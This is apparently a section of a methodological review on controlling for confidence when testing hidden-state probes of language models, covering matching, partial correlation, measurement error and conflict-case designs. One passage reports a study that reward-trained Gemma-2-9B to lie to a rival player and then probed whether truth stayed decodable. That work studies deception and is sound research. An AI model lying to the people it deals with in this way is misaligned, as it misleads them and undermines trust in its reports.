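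*Rescaling confidence* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compares *stated confidence* across scales by converting a number c on a scale from l to u to (c − l)/(u − l). The main weakness of stated confidence is that models use few of the available values, and matching on a score that hardly varies controls for almost nothing. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 10, the smaller base models often gave about 8 or 10. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one benchmark.

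Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token confidence across 30 models and eight classification tasks and found an average item-level correlation of only 0.135. The correlation is low partly because both scores often fall in a narrow range, which lowers it even if they share a source.

### What the logit difference represents

A measure that predicts correctness might still be an arbitrary score that happens to be higher for right answers. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested the more specific idea that the logit difference between two answers behaves like an ideal observer's evidence.

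In their model, the experimenter sets the true evidence Δ, which is positive if answer A is correct and negative if B is. As in signal detection theory, the observer receives only a noisy version of it,

d = Δ + ε,

where ε is the noise, and chooses A if d is positive and B if it is negative. Confidence is the probability that this choice is correct given d, which rises with the size of d. One number therefore determines both the choice and the confidence in it.

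If the logit difference follows d, it should have four signatures:

1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A grows.
2. The signed logit difference also moves toward A.
3. Among trials with equally strong evidence, a larger logit difference makes a correct choice more likely.
4. As evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference rises on correct trials and falls on errors. Plotting the two lines gives the *folded-X pattern*.

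The fourth signature appears because mistakes made when the evidence is strong are usually narrow. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, raising Δ from 0.5 to 2 increases the average size of d from 1.01 to 2.06 on correct trials and decreases it from 0.64 to 0.37 on errors.

A language model run without random sampling gives the same logits each time it receives the same input, so the researchers needed another source of noise. They generated many images with the same evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern or the position of a shape. The models judged which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or rounder. The team tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B, and also ran the contrast task on a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3. A reasoning model's logits saturate once it has written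 its answer, so the team cut its reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for the answer then.

The researchers dropped the size task for Gemma 4, where it was right only 51% of the time. All four signatures appeared in every combination of model and task they kept, except Gemma 3 on contrast, where the error line was flat. For Qwen on contrast, for example, the slope of the logit difference against evidence was +8.08 on correct trials and −1.11 on errors.

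The folded-X also appeared when Qwen compared the populations of two cities from memory. Qwen was right on only 62% of 50,000 pairs, but a larger logit difference still predicted correctness among pairs with similar population ratios. The folded-X did not appear when Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred scenes of several objects. The logit difference predicted correctness even after accounting for the amount of blur, but on errors it stayed flat or rose as the image became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues leave this result open, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody knows how it affects the model's evidence.

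The folded X-pattern cannot show which measure of confidence to control. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, showed that the pattern need not appear even when confidence is the true probability of being correct. If the observer also has good evidence about how easy each trial is, confidence rises with ease on errors as well as on correct trials. The pattern also does not identify a particular computation. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, obtained it both from models in which confidence and choice use the same variable and from models in which they use different ones. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, rules based on entropy, on the gap between the top two options and on the softmax all predicted it.

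The signatures also do not distinguish the probability of being correct from the raw strength of evidence. If the logit difference measures raw strength, the same value will mean a lower chance of being correct when the evidence is less reliable. Two groups of questions could then match on logit difference but differ in how likely their answers are to be correct. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups' accuracy at equal logit differences.

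Stated confidence seems to follow the ideal observer less closely. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* found that GPT-4's reported confidence separated correct from incorrect answers less clearly than human confidence did, and that the pattern changed with the question format. The study used only 60 questions, and human ratings also departed from a clean folded-X pattern.

### Controlling one measure can leave confidence uncontrolled

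*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides the best evidence that one measure is not enough. It used factual questions with four options. In the first phase, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B had to choose an option. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. A second measure came from a separate run, in which each model saw its own answer and picked one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The third added steering, and in the fourth the models were told to abstain below a given level of confidence.

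In the steering phase, the researchers took 25 correct answers for which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 for which the preference was weak, and steered along the difference between the two sets' average activations. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence. A statistical decomposition attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but the two sets also differed in the probability of abstaining (12% against 27%), so steering could have pushed the model toward or away from abstaining directly.

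In all four language models, stated confidence and token confidence each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.32 to 0.43. In Gemma it was 0.37, so a linear adjustment for token confidence removes only about 14% of the variance in stated confidence.

Much of the remaining 86% could be noise. To find out, the researchers trained linear probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer, the colon after "Answer". They measured R², the share of variance a prediction explains, on trials they had not used for training. At layer 37, the activations explained 0.39 of the variance in stated confidence and 0.58 of the variance in token confidence. Adding the activations to a prediction that already used the other measure gave these gains:

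| To predict | Starting from | R² added by activations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Token confidence | 0.27 |
| Token confidence | Stated confidence | 0.45 |

When the activations were already used as predictors, adding token confidence to predict stated confidence, or stated confidence to predict token confidence, raised R² by less than 0.003. Activations at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither measure.

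Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on these activations and controls for token confidence. The probe can still use the part of the activations that predicts stated confidence. If true statements also receive higher stated confidence, a residual signal will remain, and the researcher may mistake it for a separate representation of truth. Controlling only for stated confidence leaves an even larger residual signal. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because controlling for a noisy measure of confidence removes only part of that confidence's influence.

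Even controlling for both measures may not be enough. After the researchers did so, the activations still predicted later abstention with an AUC of 0.77. Also controlling for the full distribution over the four options, the entropy, and the margin between the top two options lowered the AUC only to 0.75. The study does not determine whether the remaining signal is a form of confidence that none of these measures captures or something else that affects abstention.

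### The same answer under different prompts

A confidence score also depends on how the researcher measures it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct, then kept the answers fixed and measured their token probabilities in several contexts. The average score, a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the context changed how the answers ranked as well as the level of their scores.

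This also changed the comparison with stated confidence, whose AUC was 0.702. On average, stated confidence was better than token confidence in the bare context and worse in the original one. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little effect. In multiple-choice tasks, where even the bare prompt asked for a single letter, the change in AUC was much smaller and never changed which measure was better.

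Differences of this kind can accidentally create a strength confound. Kim and Kang compared two answers to the same question in the prompt that had produced one of them, and that answer scored 0.187 higher on average. A study that generates one group of answers in the scoring prompt and takes the other group from elsewhere would therefore find a difference in confidence caused by its own procedure. Stated confidence has a similar weakness, since it rose by 0.114 when one correct form of an answer was replaced with the dataset's preferred form.

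Reasoning changes stated confidence too. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how long DeepSeek R1-32B reasoned before it answered. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUC of its stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its uncertainty and has to explore possible answers first. But semantic entropy, computed from ten answers given without any reasoning, reached an AUC of 0.89 on the same questions, so the model's output distribution already contained the information, even though its stated confidence reflected little of it.

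### A rule for choosing

A researcher should first write down the rival explanation that the control has to remove, and then choose the measure that carries it.

| Rival explanation | Measure to control |
|---|---|
| The model prefers its answer more strongly to the main alternative | Logit margin |
| The model leans toward "yes" | Yes–no logit difference, with its sign |
| The model has fewer different answers in play | Semantic entropy |
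| The model would judge the answer to be true | Probability given to "true" |
| The model is readier to stand by its answer | Stated confidence |

The sign matters in the second row because matching only on the size of the logit difference would treat a confident "yes" and a confident "no" as equal. The last row draws on *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to an answer than of whether the answer was correct. Token confidence predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. It accounted for 42% to 87% of the variance in correctness that the measures explained together, while stated confidence typically made a unique contribution of 2%.

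The confidence measure should not repeat the definition of the target. The invented study of recall defined recall by consistency across rewordings, which is close to agreement among samples, so the logit margin is a better measure of confidence there.

The researcher should take token measures from the same prompt and run as the activations, and check that the chosen measure varies within both groups. If the rival explanation is confidence in general, no single measure captures it, so the researcher has to control for several measures together and can claim only that those measures do not fully explain the signal.

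## Matching on confidence and adjusting for it statistically

After choosing a measure of confidence, a researcher tests whether the probe still predicts the target among cases with equal confidence. The usual steps are to check that the two groups overlap in confidence, match cases across the groups, compare them within bands of similar confidence, adjust for any remaining difference by regression or partial correlation, and compare the probe with a classifier that uses only confidence. A mistake at any step can produce a false residual signal or remove a real one.

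### Checking for overlap

In the invented study of recall, every recalled answer had higher confidence than every guess, so no method can compare the two groups at equal confidence. A regression will still produce an adjusted difference, but it does so by extending the trend among the guesses into a range that contains no guesses. The result therefore depends on the shape the researcher assumed for that trend. It is better to plot both confidence distributions first and compare the groups only where both have a reasonable number of cases. The conclusion then applies only to that range. If no such range exists, the researcher needs new test cases.

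In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had groups with and without overlap in the same dataset. They restarted Qwen3 models from various points in mathematical reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, and counted how often the models then got the answer right. In "near misses", the model could still succeed from late in its reasoning. In a second group, a single step ended its chances. In "capability gaps", it had almost no chance from the start. They then measured how often a correctness probe gave these wrong answers at least a 50% chance of being right. In the 8B model, the probe did so on 47% of near misses and 81% of cases with a fatal step.

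These two groups overlapped in the highest success rate the model had at any point, so the researchers could compare them within bins of that rate. They then fitted a regression that also controlled for reasoning length, answer position and problem difficulty. The difference shrank from 34 percentage points to 12.5. In the 4B model the adjusted difference was only 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum the researchers had set in advance for an effect to count. Capability gaps have a highest success rate of 10% or less by definition, and the other groups have more than 10%, so the researchers reported comparisons with capability gaps without controls.

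### Matching pairs and comparing within strata

Where the groups overlap, the simplest method is to pair each recalled answer with a guess of nearly the same confidence and drop the rest. Stratifying keeps more of the data. The researcher divides the confidence scale into bands and computes the probe's AUC using only pairs from the same band. If the AUC is 0.9 over the whole dataset and 0.5 within bands, the probe has probably detected only confidence. The bands have to be narrow, because in a band from 60% to 80% the recalled answers will still tend to be the more confident ones. To check that they are narrow enough, the researcher can compute the AUC of confidence itself within the bands, which should be close to 0.5.

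Matching on a noisy measure of confidence leaves a difference in true confidence because of regression to the mean. Suppose that true confidence, on a log-odds scale, averages 2 for recalled answers and 0 for guesses, and that the measure has a reliability of 70%, meaning that 70% of the variance in measured scores within each group reflects true differences. A recalled answer with a measured score of 1 is below its group's average, partly because of noise, and its expected true confidence is 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. A guess with the same measured score is above its group's average, and its expected true confidence is 0.7. The matched answers therefore still differ by 0.6 on average, which is 30% of the original gap. If scores are normally distributed, the share of the gap that remains after matching is one minus the reliability.

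Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes the same error in studies of unconscious learning and perception. Researchers often select the participants, trials or items for which awareness seemed absent, and infer unconscious processing if performance is still above chance. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains that some trials get the lowest visibility rating only because ratings are noisy, so the selected stimuli were more visible than their ratings suggest.

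Researchers can guard against this by measuring confidence twice, perhaps with two wordings of the prompt, then matching the groups on the first measurement and comparing them on the second. If the groups differ on the second measurement, the matching has not worked.

### Building the match into the experiment

Research on conscious perception provides an earlier example of matching. People usually process a stimulus better when they are aware of it, so a brain response that seems to reflect awareness may only reflect better processing. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* calls this the potential confound of signal processing capacity. Lau and Passingham (2006) addressed it by showing people shapes followed by a visual mask. At two timings of the mask, people identified the shapes equally well but reported seeing them more often at one timing than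 at the other. A difference in brain activity between the two conditions was therefore unlikely to come from a difference in performance.

This effect is called relative blindsight, after a condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex can discriminate stimuli they report not seeing. *The nature of blindsight* describes a similar comparison within individual patients, who report awareness on the sighted side of their visual field but not on the blind side, even when they perform equally well on both. These studies hold performance constant and let awareness or confidence vary. Studies of language models usually need to hold confidence constant instead and let the property of interest vary.

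Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, matched probabilities in this way to test whether models recognise the start of an answer they failed to produce. When given the first token of the correct answer, 16 open models corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. But the first token is also a clue to the answer. Someone told that the capital of Australia starts with "C" might guess Canberra without having known it.

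To separate recognition from guessing, the team took questions for which the correct answer's first token was not among the model's likely candidates. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a date, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer. Every token was therefore the right hint for one question and a wrong hint for another, which cancels any effect of the token itself. The main analysis kept only questions where the model's log-probabilities for the two tokens differed by at most 1, so neither token was more than about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

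Right and wrong hints changed the model's answer about equally often (74% and 78% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B). However, in the four models tested, the rest of the answer had lower entropy after the right hint on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The matching mattered because this rate fell to about chance when the wrong start was much more probable than the right one.

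The result is good evidence that the models encoded some information about the correct answer beyond its type and the probability of its first token, but weaker evidence that they encoded the answer itself. There were only seven answer types, so a correct start might also fit the question better in some other way, such as suggesting a name from the right country. Sok and colleagues got the same result with finer types in Llama 3.1 8B.

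### Partial correlation and measurement error

Matching discards data and becomes difficult with several measures of confidence. Partial correlation uses every case instead. Let P be the probe's score, E whether the answer is an error, and U the model's uncertainty, which is confidence with its sign reversed. The correlation between P and E after controlling for U is

r(PE·U) = (r(PE) − r(PU) · r(EU)) / √[(1 − r(PU)²)(1 − r(EU)²)].

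The numerator subtracts the correlation we would expect if uncertainty were the only link between the probe and the errors. We can also compute the partial correlation by predicting P and E from U with two linear regressions and correlating the residuals.

Suppose the probe correlates 0.42 with errors and 0.7 with uncertainty, and uncertainty correlates 0.6 with errors. Since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the partial correlation between the probe and errors is zero, meaning they have no linear relationship once uncertainty is controlled for.

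Now suppose the researcher's measure of uncertainty has a reliability of 0.7. Random error multiplies each correlation with uncertainty by √0.7, so the observed values are 0.586 with the probe and 0.502 with errors. Their product is only 0.294, and the partial correlation becomes

(0.42 − 0.294) / √[(1 − 0.343)(1 − 0.252)] = 0.126 / 0.701 = 0.18.

This looks like a second signal, but it is the part of uncertainty that the measure missed. The size of the error depends on the reliability:

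| Reliability of the uncertainty measure | Partial correlation (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |

Collecting more data makes the mistake more likely. A partial correlation of 0.18 is statistically significant with 200 answers, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied this problem in psychology, where researchers often claim that a new test predicts something beyond existing tests. They found that false positives were most common with large samples and moderately reliable measures, and that the rate approached 100% in some cases.

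If the reliability is known, the researcher can divide each observed correlation with uncertainty by the square root of the reliability, which recovers 0.7 and 0.6 in the example. The correlation between two separate measurements of uncertainty is one estimate of reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the confounder as an unobserved variable behind several imperfect measures. Either method will correct too little if the measurements share errors, which can happen when two prompts contain the same biased instruction.

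A token probability can be an imperfect measure of the confidence that the rival explanation refers to, so it can have measurement error even though the same input always gives the same logits. One sign of this is Kim and Kang's finding that an answer's score changes with its prompt.

A nonlinear relationship between confidence and a probe's score can produce a false signal even without noise. Suppose the score is the log-odds of the model's confidence, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at a confidence of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. A straight line through the first two points predicts only 2.7 at 99%. If the recalled answers cluster near 99%, their scores will still look too high after a linear adjustment, even though the scores depend only on confidence. Researchers can reduce this error by using log-odds, comparing answers within narrow bands of confidence, or fitting a curve. Rank correlations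 help with skewed scales, but a partial rank correlation still assumes a straight-line relationship between the ranks.

Over-control causes the opposite mistake. In the earlier mediator example, knowing a fact made a model less likely to abstain by raising its confidence. With missing knowledge as P and abstention as E, the same three correlations could arise, and the partial correlation would again be zero even though the effect is real. The formula gives the same result whether uncertainty is a common cause or a step on the causal path, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as an intervention, to tell which it is.

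Controlling for confidence can also remove the signal under study. If a model computes its stated confidence from an internal truth signal, adjusting for stated confidence will remove much of that signal and make a successful truth probe look redundant.

### Comparing the probe with a fitted baseline

A probe has thousands of trained weights, so it is unfair to compare it with a confidence score not fitted to the task. A stricter baseline is a classifier trained on confidence measures alone, with the same labels and the same training and test split. Fitting helps most when the baseline combines several measures, since rescaling a single measure does not change how it ranks the cases. The researcher should then check whether adding the activations improves this baseline on the same test cases.

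*Confidence Without Cause*, the study of shortcuts in physics, made both comparisons. Its problems came in families of four versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct counted as sensitive to the detail if changing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. The probe's small lead over the fitted entropy baseline, described earlier, was an AUC of 0.760 against 0.727. Adding activations to a combined baseline of nine measurements raised its AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to +0.137. The combined baseline did worse than entropy alone, probably because 135 families are too few to fit nine measurements well. Researchers should therefore report their strongest baseline, even if it uses fewer measurements than the others.

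Difficulty was another possible explanation. A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly also predicted sensitivity, with an AUC of 0.766, slightly higher than the probe trained to predict sensitivity. When the researchers removed what the correctness probe could explain, the sensitivity probe still scored 0.738, so they concluded that it detects something beyond difficulty. They may be right, but the correctness probe is a noisy measure of difficulty, and controlling for a noisy measure can leave part of the confound in place, as in the measurement-error example.

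### How much of a probe's signal is confidence?

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied several of these controls to a large set of models. The study's probes predict a model's *loss* at each token of a text. Loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigned to the token that came next, so it is high when the model gave that token a low probability.

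The study removes confidence from the target before training the probe. A linear regression predicts loss from the highest token probability and the norm (length) of the activation vector. Tokens with more loss than predicted get the label 1, and the others get 0. A linear probe on one layer learns to predict these labels. The final score is the partial rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss, controlling again for the same two variables.

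Carmichael reports how the correlation changed as controls were added in three models:

| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Highest probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Highest probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Highest probability, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models from six families, controlling for the highest probability and the norm removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). In GPT-2, replacing the linear control with a small neural network that took the same two inputs left a correlation of 0.319, so a curved relationship between confidence and loss doesn't explain the remainder.

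Even these figures may understate the role of confidence, because they leave out entropy. A well-calibrated model's expected loss at a token equals the entropy of its output distribution, so entropy is a more natural control for loss than the highest probability. With entropy included, the controls removed 59% of the raw correlation in GPT-2 and 84% in Qwen. The remaining correlation in Qwen, 0.103, is below the study's detection floor of 0.15. Random and shuffled probes score near or below that floor.

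Because the last layer's activations determine all the logits, a control based on them covers more of the output than any list of confidence measures. Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict loss from these activations and controlled for its prediction along with the highest probability and the norm. The correlation in GPT-2 fell to 0.140. Making the network up to eight times wider did not change the result for Qwen 2.5 7B. The mid-layer probe therefore had some information that these predictors did not recover from the last layer. But a correlation of zero would not have ruled out a separate computation in the middle layers, because the model could have passed the result of that computation to the last layer, where the control would have removed it.

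The strength of the remaining signal differed greatly between models. The Pythia models share their training data and tokenizer, but three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while six other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. One of those three, the 1.4B model, reached 0.314 early in training, then lost most of the signal while its text predictions kept improving. In the Llama 3.2 family, the 1B model scored 0.286 and the 3B model scored 0.091. A remaining signal in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model in the same family has it too.

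The method risks circularity because it removes confidence from the target and then controls for the same variables in the evaluation. The study checked for this in several ways. Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the scores of four models by at most 0.017. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 in GPT-2, compared with 0.292 for the real probe, and untrained probes scored close to zero. Simple statistics of the activations, such as the share of active units, did not predict the target.

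These checks make it unlikely that the procedure creates a signal from nothing. They do not show that the two control variables capture all of the model's confidence, and the entropy results suggest that the variables miss some of it. The study also treats the failure of a probe trained on web text (−0.029 in Qwen 2.5 7B) as evidence that the target is not trivial to predict, but this failure also shows that the result depends on the training text. Probes trained on Wikipedia did transfer to web text, keeping 45% to 75% of their signal.

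The practical benefit was small. When the GPT-2 probe and a confidence score each flagged 10% of tokens, the probe caught 10.8% of all errors that confidence had missed, but a random ranking would have caught 8.1%. At 20% flagged, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%. The probes were also close to chance at detecting fluent falsehoods that models stated confidently, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57. The probes detect unexpectedly high loss on the next token, which is different from detecting whether a statement is true.

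### Question difficulty as a confound

Hard questions tend to lower a model's confidence and raise its error rate, and they often differ from easy questions in length, topic or wording. A probe can therefore predict errors by detecting hard questions, without picking up anything about how the model handled a particular question. Controlling for confidence removes this effect only to the extent that confidence tracks difficulty.

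*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, its subject and how obscure it was. On 784 factual questions, a correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the strongest of these classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points, less than the usual variation between test folds. That lead was slightly inflated, because the probe's score was the best of 29 layers and the baseline's was the best of only four classifiers. But the probe for Llama 3.2 3B led by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions, so features of the question do not explain every such result.

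In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models' confidence reflects their own abilities or a shared sense of which questions are hard. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question before attempting it. Following signal detection theory, they assumed that each yes or no depended on whether a graded signal crossed a threshold, and they estimated how strongly these signals correlated across models. On factual questions from SQuAD, with the supporting passages removed, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variance in confidence. The models differed mainly in how high their thresholds were.

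If a model's confidence reflects its own abilities, a model that predicts it can answer a question should do better on that question than a model that predicts it can't. On SQuAD, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037, and it disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared models of similar overall accuracy. In mathematics, a relationship remained after this matching, but it came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason, and the reasoning models had often solved the problem before predicting whether they could.

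Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier post on 19 models, reproduced each model's yes–no answers with roughly 80% agreement by steering a separate model, Mistral-7B. The steering vector came from the difference between "yes" and "no" responses, so the result supports the idea that models differ in their thresholds more than the idea that they share a sense of difficulty.

Given the shared factor, a researcher could also control for difficulty by using the average confidence of other models as a measure of it. In Moran and Whiting's tests, the average judgement of all the models predicted GPT-4o's success in mathematics with an AUC of 0.742, compared with 0.630 for GPT-4o's own repeated judgements. The average was better in six of the seven combinations of model and benchmark they tested. The evidence for a single shared factor is strongest for factual questions, because the statistical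 assumptions behind the analysis failed on some of the mathematics and coding tasks.

Comparing two attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant without measuring it. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used this method on Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. A probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on a logic question, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether that answer would be correct. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

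Much of this advantage disappeared when the baseline included question difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, adding activations to token confidence raised the AUC by 0.153. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, the gain was only 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to +0.109. Earlier versions of the analysis had not controlled properly for such features, because they compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of control variables, which left the controls with almost no weight. Researchers who combine activations with controls should check that the controls still affect the prediction.

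In 73 test pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). Token confidence and the question features together did so 52% of the time, so neither difficulty nor this measure of confidence explains the result. But two attempts at the same question can differ in other ways, such as how early the answer appears. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the correct one 78% of the time. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and only 52% of the rest, so it may have detected that the model was about to answer too soon.

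A simple classifier based on the words in the question and those 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75%, so the visible text already contained much of the same information. Kirin repeated the within-question test on school mathematics problems and on a second version of the model. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53% and 57% of pairs, and both intervals included chance.

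## Test cases in which confidence and the target disagree

Matching and statistical adjustment both depend on cases in which confidence and the target disagree. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 answers, half with the target property and half without. Confidence is high for 98% of the answers with the property and low for 98% of those without it. A probe that detects only confidence will then classify 980 answers correctly. All the evidence that it doesn't detect the target comes from the other 20 answers, and a few wrong labels could hide that evidence.

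Regression has the same problem. If the correlation between confidence and the target is r, the variance of the target's estimated coefficient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). That factor is about 13 in this dataset, where r is 0.96, and about 50 when r is 0.99. When r is 1, the data do not determine the coefficient.

Testing on held-out data from the same source will not reveal the problem. A random split preserves the 98% agreement between confidence and the target, so a probe that detects only confidence will still score about 98%.

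### When two labels are identical

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied *perfect aliasing*, the extreme case in which two labels agree on every training example. Language models played a game in which the prompt gave them a secret bit, 0 or 1. They were supposed to report the bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the truth is always the answer the task prescribes, so a probe trained only on those trials receives the same labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

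On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to one. An AUC of 0.1 for truth is the same result as 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A researcher who calculated only the AUC for truth might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely. On rival trials, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUC for truth of 0.006 at the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still decodable. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. It may also have used a copy of the ally/rival bit from the prompt. When an instructed version of the model had to infer that bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds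 of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas the bit was readable by layer 4 when the prompt stated it.

Probes trained on identical labels can track different properties on new cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that differed in the system prompt used for their training data. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUC for truth of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

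### The two-by-two design

The solution is to collect cases with every combination of target and confidence. Here are invented mean scores from a probe that is supposed to detect the target:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | 9 | 4 |
| Target absent | 7 | 2 |

The effect of the target is the difference between the rows, which is 2 at both high confidence (9 − 7) and low confidence (4 − 2). The effect of confidence is the difference between the columns, which is 5 in both rows. An ordinary dataset consists mostly of the cells with means of 9 and 2. Their difference, 7, is the sum of the two effects, and a researcher with only those cells could not tell how much of that difference came from each.

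The other two cells contain the *conflict cases*, in which the target is present but confidence is low, or the target is absent but confidence is high. A probe that detected only the target would score the first kind higher, while one that detected only confidence would score the second kind higher. Here the second kind scores higher, 7 against 4, because confidence has the larger effect. The difference between the rows shows that the probe still carries some information about the target. Conflict cases alone show only which effect is stronger, so a researcher needs all four cells to learn whether the weaker one exists.

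The target's effect may also depend on confidence. If the top-left mean were 13, the target would add 6 points at high confidence and 2 at low confidence. Such an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement, as in the example with two thresholds.

The two cells in a column can still differ in average confidence, as with wide confidence bands, so the researcher should also match confidence within each column.

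### Correctness against the model's own judgement

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* applied this design to four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The target was whether an answer was correct, and the rival was whether the model judged it to be correct. The models answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a character in a film.

Each model answered every question eight times. The study kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. An answer counted as endorsed if the probability of "yes" was at least 70% and as rejected if it was at most 30%. Each answer had to meet one of these conditions. The study took activations from the last token of the answer, before asking the model about its belief.

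The first test used a direction found in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right answers. The study found this direction on mathematics and tested it on films, then did the reverse, which gave eight comparisons across the four models. In all eight, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than right answers that it rejected, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The direction therefore tracked the model's judgement more than correctness, although its training labels marked only whether each answer was correct.

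The study then used all four cells to estimate a separate direction for each property, as in the invented example. These are the AUCs on conflict cases:

| Test | Self-judgement direction, endorsed above rejected | Correctness direction, right above wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, new questions | 0.649–0.915 | 0.219–0.693 |
| Mathematics to films, or the reverse | 0.572–0.928 | 0.167–0.441 |
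| Mathematics or films to MMLU or TruthfulQA | 0.544–0.823 | 0.206–0.487 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, and TruthfulQA is one of common misconceptions. The correctness direction performed above chance in only one of the 32 tests, Llama-3.1-8B on new mathematics questions.

The correctness direction may still have contained information about correctness despite the AUCs below 0.5. In a comparison of all four kinds of answer to the same questions, scores along this direction rose with correctness in all eight transfers between mathematics and films. They rose about two to four times as much with self-judgement. Even the effect of correctness could partly reflect confidence, because right answers may have received stronger endorsements than wrong ones within the same cell.

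Answer likelihood did not explain the advantage of the self-judgement direction. After the study removed from the scores what an answer's average token log-probability and length could predict, the self-judgement direction still had the higher AUC in all eight transfers, by 0.180 to 0.751. After matching on the combined length of prompt and answer, the smallest advantage was 0.198. On film questions, token log-probability favoured correct but rejected answers in all four models, so controlling only for token confidence would have missed the confound.

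The self-judgement labels also have limits, since a "yes" may reflect familiarity, fluency or willingness to stand by an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) found a related pattern in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. A probe was trained on the first answer and then left unchanged, and its output moved with the answer the model kept after the user replied.

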